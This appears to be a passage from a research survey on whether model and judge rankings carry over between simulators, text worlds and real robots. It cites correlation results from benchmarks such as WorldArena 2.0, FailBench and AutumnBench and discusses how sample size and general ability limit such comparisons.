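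The evidence is mixed on whether models rank the same in simulation as on real robots. Zhou and colleagues found that five models' ranking in the repaired physics engine followed their ranking on a real robot. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), which tests models that predict what a robot's actions will do, reports correlations of only 0.35 and 0.52 between results in two simulators and results on real robots. Neither correlation is statistically significant, because there were few models and many of them never succeeded on the real robot. With so few models, one or two changes in the ranking can alter a correlation substantially.

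### Has anyone run a matched test?

Two literature searches in October 2026 found no study that scores the same judge on matched text and physical episodes, and none that checks whether models rank in the same order in text worlds as on robots. The searches were brief, so such studies may exist.

FailBench comes closest for judges, although it has no text version. Its 13 judges rank almost identically on real and simulated recordings, with a correlation of 0.95. But the two sets of recordings show different episodes, and the judges' scores vary so widely, from chance to 77%, that a rough ordering is easy to reproduce. Someone who picked the best judge on one of the two simulated collections would choose Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which scores 79% there but averages 68% on real recordings, where Gemini 3 Flash averages 76%.

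A ranking study for text worlds could start from published scores, as *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) does for AutumnBench, a simulated test of how well models learn the way an environment works. AutumnBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but only 0.26 with scores on a mathematics competition. For judges, researchers could compare accuracy on ScienceWorld's refusals with accuracy on FailBench. They would need a fair number of models, because the correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant with six models, but only about 0.56 with 13.

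Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so a high correlation between judges' text-world scores and their results on robots wouldn't prove that the text world measures feasibility. AutumnBench's low correlation with mathematics suggests that general ability isn't the whole explanation there. A study of judges could check for this by using the version without a scene. If scores on that version predicted judges' results on robots as well as their text-world scores did, the text world would be adding nothing.
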